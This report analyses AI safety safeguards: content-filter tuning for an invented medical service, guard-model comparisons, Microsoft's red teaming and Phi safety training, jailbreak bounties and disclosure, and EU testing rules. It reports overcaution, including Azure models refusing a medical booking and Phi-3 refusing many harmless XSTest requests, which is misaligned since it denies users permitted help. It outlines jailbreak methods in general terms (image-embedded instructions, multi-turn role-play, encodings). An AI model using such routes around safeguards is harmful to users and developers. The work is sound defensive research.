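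Another customer may have mistaken the model's own refusals for the work of the content filter. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, reported refusals of requests as harmless as booking a medical appointment, even with the violence and self-harm filters at their loosest settings. The replies were polite apologies, whereas Microsoft's filter normally returns an error that names the category, so the refusals probably came from the model's training, which no filter setting can change.

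The invented company first needs a test set to choose its thresholds. Clinicians write 400 messages about self-harm that the service should answer and 100 dangerous requests that it should refuse. They word the same request in several ways, as Karne did. They also include long conversations, messages in every language the service supports, and uploaded letters with hidden instructions. The company sets aside some messages for a final check, so that it doesn't choose settings that work only on the examples it has tried. It builds similar sets for sexual health and violence.

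The self-harm tests give these invented results:

| Lowest severity blocked in requests | Legitimate messages blocked, of 400 | Dangerous requests blocked, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 180 | 99 |
| Medium (default) | 60 | 95 |
| High | 8 | 82 |

If 200 patients a day write about self-harm for legitimate reasons, the default setting will turn away 30 of them and the high setting four. If the service also gets two dangerous requests a day, the high setting will let through about one more every four days than the default will. Because the recall estimate is based on only 100 dangerous examples, the high setting's true recall could plausibly be from about 73% to 88%.

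The company sets the filter threshold to high for requests and keeps it at medium for answers. A supportive reply to a suicidal patient should rate as safe or low, while a reply that describes a suicide method should rate at least medium. The model may also refuse some of the dangerous requests, but the filters and the model miss some of the same ones, so the company has to test them together.

Blocking a message from someone in crisis is a poor response, even when the filter is right to block it. Elhanafy (2025) asked about filters on agents on Microsoft's forum, and a reply suggested designing the agent to detect signs of self-harm and call a tool the company has built for that purpose. Because Microsoft's filter can stop a message before the agent processes it, the medical company should run its own check first and show the patient a crisis line whatever the filter does.

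Microsoft lets customers choose a filter configuration for each request, so the company could use a looser one for licensed clinicians. Because the chosen configuration overrides the model's usual filter, the company's server should select it after checking the clinician's login, and the user's app should not be able to change it.

The company also needs its own logs, because Microsoft does not store requests or answers for content filtering. For each exchange, the company should record the category and severity, whether the filter blocked anything and at which point, the language, and the versions of the model and filter settings. It should distinguish filter blocks from model refusals, and note whether the patient reworded the question or gave up. Microsoft also returns severity ratings for content it allows, so staff can review the medium-rated requests that the new setting lets through.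 Health conversations are sensitive, so the company should keep the full text only for cases that need review, delete it quickly and limit who can read it.

### Filters a company can run itself

A company that finds Microsoft's categories unsuitable can add its own filter. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are both free to download. Llama Guard classifiers learn a fixed list of harms in training, while gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy each time it classifies a text. The medical company could write a policy that allows patients to describe suicidal thoughts but forbids the model from giving them methods, and change it the same afternoon if it worked badly. *LPG* (2026) notes that Llama Guard 3 can't adapt to custom policies in this way.

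This flexibility means more work for the company, because gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no default policy. *AprielGuard* (2025), which compared several such filters, had to supply one for its tests. OpenAI recommends the model when a company has too few examples to train a good classifier, or when a clear explanation of each decision matters more than speed.

| | Microsoft's filter | Llama Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard | General-purpose model as judge |
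|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines harm | Microsoft, with adjustable thresholds | Meta, in training | The company, in a written policy | The company, in a prompt |
| How to change the definition | Limited to thresholds and word lists | Retrain the model | Edit the policy | Edit the prompt |
| Who runs it | Microsoft | The company | The company | Usually the model's developer |
| Main cost in use | Delay at each check | Hosting | Hosting and slow reasoning | Slow and often expensive calls |

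OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results from a test in which the models applied several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model classified 46.3% of texts correctly and the smaller 43.6%. The all-or-nothing scoring lowers these figures, since a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, in its reasoning version, scored 43.2% on the same test.

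Long policies remain a problem for gpt-oss-safeguard. *SafePyramid* (2026) found that the model did much better when researchers organised the relevant parts of a policy for each rule than when it had to process the whole policy. A company could therefore check a few rules at a time, though it would have to run the model more often. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The company runs an internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard as the second stage of a cascade, sometimes after the user has received the answer.

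The most useful independent comparison is *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026). It tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including specialised filters such as Llama Guard 4 and general-purpose models instructed to act as filters. The best systems of both types caught 93–96% of plainly harmful content, with similarly low false-positive rates. The specialised filters were typically about five times faster. Cost depended more on how a system was hosted than on its type.

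The ranking changed when Waibl and colleagues disguised requests with 13 jailbreak techniques, including encodings, role-play and rare languages. General-purpose models typically had higher recall than specialised filters on three of four sets of jailbreaks and produced fewer false positives, but they were slower, and calls to the most advanced commercial models cost roughly ten to 100 times as much. For prompt injections, the two best dedicated detectors beat the general-purpose models. A company may therefore need one filter for harmful content and another for attacks, which adds further delay.

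These results are more useful for choosing which systems to try than for predicting how they would perform in the medical service. The researchers deliberately left out borderline content, which the service would find hardest to classify. Their main set of requests contained only 300 harmless examples, so a filter that wrongly blocked none of them could still block up to 1% of ordinary requests. The attacks were also fixed in advance instead of adapting to each filter.

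More recent work suggests that companies may not need a large model to read custom policies. *AdaGuard* (2026) introduced a filter with four billion parameters. It scored about 90 out of 100 on a combined accuracy measure, within 0.2 points of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which has 20 billion parameters. The filter's developers chose the tests, so the result needs independent confirmation.

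A filter that follows written instructions can also be vulnerable to instructions in the text it is judging. In one of OpenAI's tests, user messages were designed to make the model produce a phrase that its instructions forbade. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both worse than the general-purpose models OpenAI built them from. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, where it doesn't recommend using these models, so the rates may not apply to classification. Still, anyone using one as a filter should test it with text that contains instructions on how to classify it.

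Evidence on other languages is weaker. On a translated test of general knowledge, the smaller model scored 82% in Spanish, 64% in Swahili and 53% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. The test measures how well the model understands each language. It doesn't measure how well the model spots harm, but a model that misunderstands a message is unlikely to classify it reliably.

### Microsoft's AI red team

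Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to investigate what could go wrong in its finished products besides the choice of filter. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, report that by October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

The red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. This gives the testers some independence, because they don't have to defend a design or finish a product on time. But they still work for Microsoft and depend on the product teams to act on their findings. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe individual fixes but don't report what share of the findings led to one or how long the fixes took.

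The red team first identifies the harm a product could cause, then looks for ways to cause it. The same model may pose little risk when it helps with creative writing but much more when it summarises patients' records. A hospital therefore can't rely on a test of the model alone to judge whether its own product is safe.

Simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. One model that could process images usually refused harmful requests typed in the prompt, but often complied when testers put the instructions in an image. Testers also found ordinary software flaws. A video-processing service used an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a malicious file. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network. A content filter would not have fixed this flaw or the ones CAISI found in ChatGPT agent.

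Many of the red team's tests involve no attacker. Testers have posed as people who were grieving, seeking mental health advice or thinking about self-harm. Microsoft was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when someone deliberately extracts it. Most of the tests described in earlier sections concern deliberate misuse, but a medical service might encounter patients in distress far more often.

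Microsoft's red team uses PyRIT, a free tool it built to generate attacks, run conversations and score the answers automatically. The team found that a language model could reliably score simple questions, such as whether an answer contained hate speech, but was less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team needed experts. Automation also let the team repeat an attack many times to estimate how often it worked.

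### The break-fix cycle on Phi

Red-team findings can change a model as well as the software around it, as they did with Microsoft's Phi models. These models are small enough to download, and some run on a phone, so Microsoft can't put its cloud filter around every copy. The models' own training has to provide more of the protection.

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle that Microsoft repeated several times. Developers collected examples of safe and unsafe answers and trained the model on them, along with ordinary examples to keep it useful. They ran automated safety tests and sent the most promising versions to the red team. The red team tested these versions both as a typical user who simply asks for harmful content and as a moderately skilled attacker who uses known jailbreaks. The developers then used the weaknesses it found to create training data for the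 next round.

After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to the red team's prompts, though the red team's findings had also been used in training. Microsoft's later multilingual model, Phi-3.5-MoE, usually refused direct requests and common jailbreaks in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Testers could still get harmful content in all four languages through role-play over several messages.

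The training also left some models too cautious. The public test XSTest includes 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

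Microsoft explained these results as a trade-off between safety and helpfulness and said Llama 3 only slightly outperformed Phi-3-medium. But Llama 3 refused slightly more of the harmful requests than Phi-3-medium did and only a fifth as many of the harmless ones. The trade-off is real, but Meta's result shows that Microsoft could have managed it much better.

According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft reused the same training data for larger Phi models, with slightly more examples. This saved work but may have missed weaknesses that appear only in larger models. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models understand more kinds of encoding, so attackers have more ways to disguise a request.

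The Phi-3 results date from 2024, so they can't show how safe Microsoft's current models are. Others still use the method, and OpenAI has automated much of it with GPT-Red. In November 2026 Microsoft was offering customers tools to run a similar cycle themselves. *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026) describes an AI Red Teaming Agent that automatically attacks a customer's product, and evaluations that measure whether the product's safety controls work before and after release. The customer still has to decide what counts as harm and fix the problems the tools find.

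### Who is responsible for what

Microsoft makes customers responsible for making sure their products follow its code of conduct. In practice, Microsoft and its customers control different safeguards, and problems can arise when one assumes the other has dealt with a risk.

| Task | Who can do it | How a gap can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse | The model's developer | The developer doesn't know who will use each product |
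| Provide the content filter | The cloud provider | The categories or tested languages don't suit the product |
| Set thresholds and turn on optional detectors | The product's builder | The builder assumes that the defaults cover everything |
| Test the complete product | The product's builder | The builder relies on tests of the model alone |
| Decide what users see after a block | The product's builder | A person in crisis gets an error message |
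| Investigate repeated misuse | All three, from different records | Each sees only part of an attacker's activity |

The builder has the most to do, though it often has the least expertise and can't inspect how the model or the filter works. It also can't fix every problem it finds. Müller could document that the filter was blocking legitimate transcripts, but only Microsoft could grant an exception. A developer's update may change what the model refuses even if the filter settings stay the same, so the builder should repeat its tests after every update.

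Microsoft has begun to fill some of these gaps. In November, Brady (2026) announced in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* that guardrails with custom rules were in private preview, which could eventually let builders go beyond the standard categories. Microsoft says administrators can also require minimum guardrails for all of an organisation's models, and a new dashboard shows which models and agents violate the rules.

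Central rules should prevent some accidents, such as a team releasing an agent without jailbreak detection. But if an administrator required the default self-harm filter everywhere, the rules could make the medical service worse. The service might turn away 30 patients a day while the dashboard showed that it complied with every rule. Whoever sets such a rule needs to see the builder's test results first and be able to approve exceptions.

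## Bug bounties and the reporting of jailbreaks

Müller could show that Microsoft's filter was blocking legitimate transcripts, but only Microsoft could change the filter. People who find a jailbreak also depend on the developer to fix it. Their findings are more dangerous than Müller's, because anyone who learns the method before the developer blocks it can use it. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks but require the finders to promise secrecy, while several of their competitors exclude jailbreaks from their reward programs.

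### Two private bounties for biology

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts applications at any time through HackerOne. Successful applicants receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of the newest model with its live classifiers.

OpenAI began with temporary contests. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) challenged entrants to get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five biology questions. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the contest into an ongoing program and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The table compares the two biology bounties with a newer Anthropic program for jailbreaks related to hacking.

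| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Models | The newest, with its classifiers | GPT-5.6 and later | Claude Fable 5 |
| What counts as success | A general method that draws detailed answers to a secret set of questions | One prompt that gets all five questions answered in a new chat without triggering moderation (GPT-5.5 terms) | Any potential cyber jailbreak, which Anthropic then reviews |
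| Top payment | $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | $50,000 | Nothing |
| Duration | Ongoing | Ongoing since July 2026 | Open since July 2026 |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair | Confidentiality agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications | Finders may publish after coordinating the timing |
| Telling other developers | Unclear | Unclear | Finders may do so |

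OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest was narrower than Anthropic's program. A method that takes several messages, or needs rewording for each question, would not have met OpenAI's definition but might still earn money from Anthropic, which pays on a sliding scale for detail and accuracy. Attacks that take several prompts can be just as useful to a criminal. OpenAI also promised the full reward only to the first person to clear all five questions, so someone with a different but equally good attack had less reason to report it.

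Both programs now focus on biology, so someone who finds a jailbreak that works only for chemical weapons has no obvious bounty to enter, although Anthropic's 2025 public challenge was entirely about chemical weapons.

Participants in Anthropic's program may reveal that it exists and that they take part. Without the company's consent, they may not reveal the questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, including those Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever they submit for its research and related purposes, so it can warn a competitor about a jailbreak, while the person who found it might need its consent to do so.

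OpenAI pays much more for some conventional software flaws, and its security bounty now offers up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026). In March, it opened a third program to the public, for AI safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). This program covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time, but excludes jailbreaks. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent worked about half the time, so it would have been close to the program's threshold.

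Anthropic's automated attacker now outperforms its bounty hunters, so the company may value the bounty less as a test than as a way to learn about jailbreaks already circulating. The program's stated aims include providing one legitimate channel for reporting them.

### Fewer restrictions for hacking jailbreaks

Anthropic opened its hacking program after the government's action against Fable 5. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Gleave praised its terms in their August 2026 essay on jailbreak disclosure. The terms are much looser than those for biology, and the two suspect this is because Anthropic was under outside pressure and badly needed to show the government a credible process. They would like Anthropic to extend the terms to biological and chemical weapons, and other developers to adopt them.

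Pressure is probably part of the explanation, but biology does call for some extra secrecy. Anthropic gives bounty participants a list of questions it considers dangerous, and a good answer to one of them stays dangerous after the company blocks the jailbreak that produced it. When a jailbroken model finds a software flaw, by contrast, someone can usually repair the software. This difference justifies keeping the questions and answers confidential, but it is a weaker reason for a permanent ban on mentioning that a jailbreak existed.

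Anthropic already takes a more open approach to flaws in its own websites and apps. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) lets researchers publish such flaws once they have agreed the timing with the company, and report similar ones to other companies. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue people who follow the rules. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, so the promise not to sue may not protect someone who finds a jailbreak outside a bounty program.

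### No channel, no publication, no outside grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main complaints are that many developers offer no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks, that the confidentiality agreements last indefinitely, and that developers grade the findings themselves using rubrics that outsiders can't see.

Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for governments and for developers, including OpenAI. Both stand to gain from their proposed reforms, which would bring testers more credit, more freedom and possibly more paid work. But they also risk annoying companies that FAR.AI relies on for business and access, and anyone can check much of what they say against the companies' published terms.

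Their most striking example concerns xAI, now called SpaceXAI, whose bounty program directs reports of problems with its models to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, with screenshots of several extremely harmful answers and redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. In July 2026 FAR.AI broke the safeguards on the company's Grok 4.5, possibly through a different weakness.

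The essay suggests that developers may ignore reports for fear that a record of known risks could help someone prove negligence in a lawsuit. This is speculation about motive, and ignoring a report would be a poor legal defence because the sender would still have a copy. An understaffed safety team would explain the lack of a reply equally well.

People outside the bug bounties have at least some safe way to report a weapons jailbreak to Anthropic. *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a form for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats, and the company's disclosure policy gives an email address for other jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't promise payment or a deadline for fixes on either page.

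Publishing an address for reports also doesn't guarantee that they will be answered. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a complaint from a researcher who, with collaborators from a well-known software security centre, had described several ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's chatbots in July. The researcher said that one method still worked and that the company did not answer emails. This is one person's account, and Anthropic may have considered the method minor, but the company could have said so in a short reply.

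The confidentiality agreements may be driving away some of the people the bounties need. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, users of the programmers' forum Hacker News objected that participants would have to stay silent and couldn't appeal if OpenAI rejected an entry. One said the subject interested them but signing such an agreement was a lot to ask. Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable and built Microsoft's first bug bounty, also wondered why anyone would sign one just to tell a company what was wrong with it. Some jailbreakers publish their methods on X instead, which helps criminals and is worse for everyone else.

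Developers have a reason to understate how serious a reported jailbreak is, because they like to announce that nobody found a universal one. They also have a good reason not to publish a complete rubric for weapons questions, since it would list what a useful answer contains. Anthropic has given bounty participants sample questions with marking schemes, so they know partly how it grades answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a public rubric with enough detail for an expert to tell whether a jailbreak qualifies, and ideally an appeal to an independent assessor. If a developer overruled the assessor, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

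### Google's case for leaving jailbreaks out

*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons why Google refuses to pay for reports of jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who uses it, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. Finally, any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fixing them all could be impossible.

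Google excluded jailbreaks from the separate reward program for AI flaws that it launched in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google asks people to report them with its in-product tools, which can record the model and the context. Google has also argued that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. In one test, Anthropic's quick retraining stopped nearly all the later attacks, which supports their view. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's reporting tools. A thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" produced no acknowledgement, and a form for reporting unlawful content carried a warning that Google might take no action. Both tools dealt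 with individual answers and gave users no way to describe the jailbreak method behind them.

Google's reasons are better arguments against paying for jailbreaks than against accepting reports of them. Duplicate reports hardly matter if nobody gets a reward, as in Anthropic's hacking program. A developer that can't fix every jailbreak can still fix the most dangerous ones. And a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon could harm other people, even if a rude answer may affect only the user who asked for it.

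An open channel does take a lot of staff time. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, says technology companies are receiving so many poorly researched, AI-generated reports that real software flaws are harder to spot. Jailbreak reports could be even harder to sort, because someone has to determine whether an answer about a pathogen is correct. Companies therefore have reason to ask for evidence, screen the reports and perhaps vet the people who send them, but the workload doesn't justify leaving a report like Barton-Cooper's unanswered.

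### How software companies handle reports

Software companies and security researchers argued for years about when to publish flaws before settling on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, and the company confirms it and prepares a patch. Both sides agree on an embargo, traditionally a few months at most. The company then releases the patch, and the finder publishes the flaw and gets the credit. If the company does nothing, the finder can publish anyway when the embargo ends, which gives the company a reason to act.

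When many companies' products contain the same flaw, a neutral coordinator can warn all the companies at once and organise a common publication date. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988.

When Anthropic finds flaws in others' software, it aims to share the details after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch, unless it has a compelling security reason not to. By contrast, its bounty for biology jailbreaks gives participants no date after which they may publish what they find.

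### Where the comparison breaks down

Jailbreaks are in one way easier to address than software flaws, because a developer that runs its own model can update the safeguards for every user at once, whereas a software patch protects only the people who install it.

A software patch usually removes a known flaw, while retraining a classifier only makes a jailbreak work less often. Suppose a repair cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 1%. If attempts are independent, someone who tries it 100 times still has a 63% chance of at least one success, although the developer may ban the account long before then. Small changes to the method may also restore the higher rate. A rule that lets finders publish "after the repair" therefore needs to define repair, for example by setting a maximum success rate for the original attack and a set of variations.

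Randomness also makes reports harder to confirm. Brown and Jaycox noted that when Google's staff fail to reproduce a problem, they can't tell whether the report is wrong or the problem appears only once in a hundred tries. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time, a reviewer who tries it 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it work.

Some jailbreaks may have no quick fix, and Anthropic's draft severity scale counts this toward a higher rating. Under a strict disclosure deadline, the finder would therefore publish the most serious attacks while they still worked.

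A fix by one company may also leave others exposed. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks found on small, freely downloadable models that also worked on the most advanced commercial ones. If a finder publishes such a method as soon as one developer has blocked it, attackers can use it on other developers' models. Shared software components create the same problem, and coordinators like CERT/CC exist to deal with it. But a software company can often check whether its product contains the faulty component, whereas someone has to try a jailbreak on each model to find out whether it works.

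These differences are good reasons to keep the exact prompts secret for longer than the details of a software flaw, perhaps permanently. They don't justify keeping everything secret, since a finder could still reveal that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the developer took to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose nearly this. Their version of the agreement would still keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but finders could tell governments and any other affected developer, and could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable period. The disadvantage is that other researchers couldn't check the published claims.

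Some outside testers already distinguish between kinds of jailbreak. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* from Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, treats universal jailbreaks and serious weaknesses in biology or hacking safeguards much like software flaws, and promises developers advance notice of them. It classes most other weaknesses in safeguards as "behavioral flaws". This distinction seems sensible, because a company doesn't need months of secrecy before the public learns of a minor flaw such as rudeness.

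### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. It would verify finders' identities and accept their reports year-round. Its staff would grade each jailbreak by a common rubric, with help from outside specialists, then notify all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, the finder could publish and would receive a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how serious they were and how long each developer took to fix them.

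These statistics might do more good than the bounties. A company can currently announce that its safeguards held up and leave out how often they failed. A public record of repair times would embarrass slow developers without giving attackers anything useful.

CNAS would give much of this work to US government agencies. An independent body might more easily win the trust of foreign developers and of researchers who dislike working with intelligence agencies, but it would depend on the developers for money and cooperation. Either organization would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal.

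Parts of such a market already exist. Mozilla's 0DIN program buys jailbreaks for many companies' models and publishes its scoring method, the *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*. It gives a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

V is the share of tested developers whose models the jailbreak defeats, and M is the share of tested models it defeats. R measures how many subjects it works for, and F measures the quality of the answers. If five developers' models are tested, a jailbreak that works on models from all five scores at least two points more than an otherwise identical one that works on only one developer's models. Anthropic's severity scale has no axis for how many developers' models a jailbreak works on.

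0DIN also requires a jailbreak to work on at least one model other than those of xAI, Mistral and Cohere, because it found that these broke their own rules too easily. The condition saves money, but finders can't sell 0DIN a jailbreak that works only on some of the least protected models. Gray Swan offers another outlet. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company relaunched its contest in October with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models.

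### One form for many recipients

The clearinghouse idea builds on earlier academic work. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) asked developers to protect outside researchers and help build common reporting systems. Myers reported for Stanford University that the group was discussing a pilot coordination centre with partners.

In July 2026 the group released FLARE-AI, a reporting tool. In the paper *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The survey found little evidence that developers published reports or shared them with competitors, even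 when the competitors' models might have the same weakness. Jaycox, who had helped explain Google's position on jailbreaks in 2024, co-authored the paper.

Users of FLARE-AI first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs them to the proper authorities, because sending the material can itself be a crime. Otherwise they fill in at least six fields and can add many more. The tool then produces a standard report that computers can process and suggests which developers, government agencies and databases should receive it. It doesn't store the reports, to avoid creating a central collection that thieves could target.

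Someone who finds a jailbreak can also report it to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists there review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with every affected company. They can also give the flaw an official identification number, as they do for software flaws.

FLARE-AI could save researchers a lot of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that informing a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. But at its launch the tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and its creators had not yet measured whether it increased reporting or sped up repairs. It also can't make developers read the reports they receive.

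### Sharing between developers

Developers also exchange jailbreaks directly. The Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in safeguards, threats from particular attackers and dangerous capabilities, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and that this had helped them improve their safeguards. This shows that competitors are willing to share at least some findings. The survey of reporting systems could easily have missed this exchange because it is confidential. But the update doesn't give the number of jailbreaks, name the companies that contributed them or describe any specific repair. A company could take part without sharing its most embarrassing failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want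 the Forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement.

The Forum also leaves out some important developers. In testimony to a subcommittee in June, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The company that did not answer Barton-Cooper was not among them. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies.

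## The EU code of practice and outside testers' access

Companies choose whether to join the Frontier Model Forum and whether to share their worst jailbreaks there. Most outside testing is also voluntary, since the American and British institutes test a model before release only if its developer agrees. The European Union's AI Act, however, requires developers of the most capable models to test them against attacks, and a code of practice describes how they can do this and when they need outside evaluators.

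### What signatories of the code promise

Independent experts wrote the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers who sign the chapter have to examine four dangers in particular: loss of human control over the model, large-scale manipulation of people, help with cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

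| Subject | What a signatory promises |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | Protection that holds up against attacks such as jailbreaks, given how the company releases the model |
| Internal testers | Teams that combine skill in AI with knowledge of the particular danger |
| Access | Whatever the tests need, which may include the model's activations, its written reasoning and a helpful-only version |
| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests properly |
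| Outside evaluators | Qualified, independent evaluators in addition to the internal team, with two exceptions |
| After release | Continued monitoring, and reports of serious incidents to the authorities |

A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its new model is at least as safe, for the danger in question, as one that has already gone through the process. This saves companies from repeating every test after a minor update. But a model can unintentionally lose some of its resistance between versions, as SecureBio found with an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer that assumed the new version was as safe as the old one would have had no reason to invite SecureBio to test it.

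The other exception applies when a company can't find qualified evaluators despite looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified people are scarce, especially in biology, but a company could also make the job unattractive by offering poor access or demanding strict secrecy, and then report that nobody suitable had applied.

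Signatories also promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release. The companies may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, including the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of a finding, but the delay can be longer if publication would make the danger materially worse. The limit applies to evaluators given access under this rule, so it may not protect someone who has signed a stricter bounty agreement, such as Anthropic's for biology.

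### What the Act itself requires

Companies can choose whether to sign the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the first signatories in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The EU AI Act applies to these developers if they offer their models in the EU, whether or not they signed the code. For models with systemic risk, it requires adversarial testing, measures to reduce the risks, reports of serious incidents and adequate cybersecurity. The Act allows developers to do the adversarial testing internally, so the firm commitment to use outside testers comes from the code. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while Meta, which did not sign the code, has to show this another way.

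These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

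The power to demand access may matter more than the fines, because it stops developers from avoiding awkward testers by not inviting them. But the Act applies to models on the EU market, so it might not cover one that a developer offers only to a few American partners, as Anthropic did with its first Mythos model. The Commission also needs skilled people to attack a model once it has access, and the best of them already have plenty of work.

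### Voluntary access in the United States and Britain

Neither the American CAISI nor the UK AI Security Institute has comparable power to demand access to a model. They can offer developers expertise and secret information, and both have found serious faults that the developers then fixed.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI innovation and security. The order set up a clearinghouse through which government agencies handle software vulnerabilities. Anthropic worked with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies as they developed the approach behind it. Ten days after the order came out, the government imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 offline. The government could therefore stop a model without any law on AI testing, but the export controls gave it no routine way to examine later models.

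When the controls ended, Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to important new models and their safeguards. It also promised computing power for the government's tests, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and help for the new clearinghouse.

Anthropic's promise covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. The company made it in a statement about working with the US government, and the statement does not require it to give a foreign institute access. Anthropic argued that strong regulation should eventually make such rules law and apply them equally to all leading developers.

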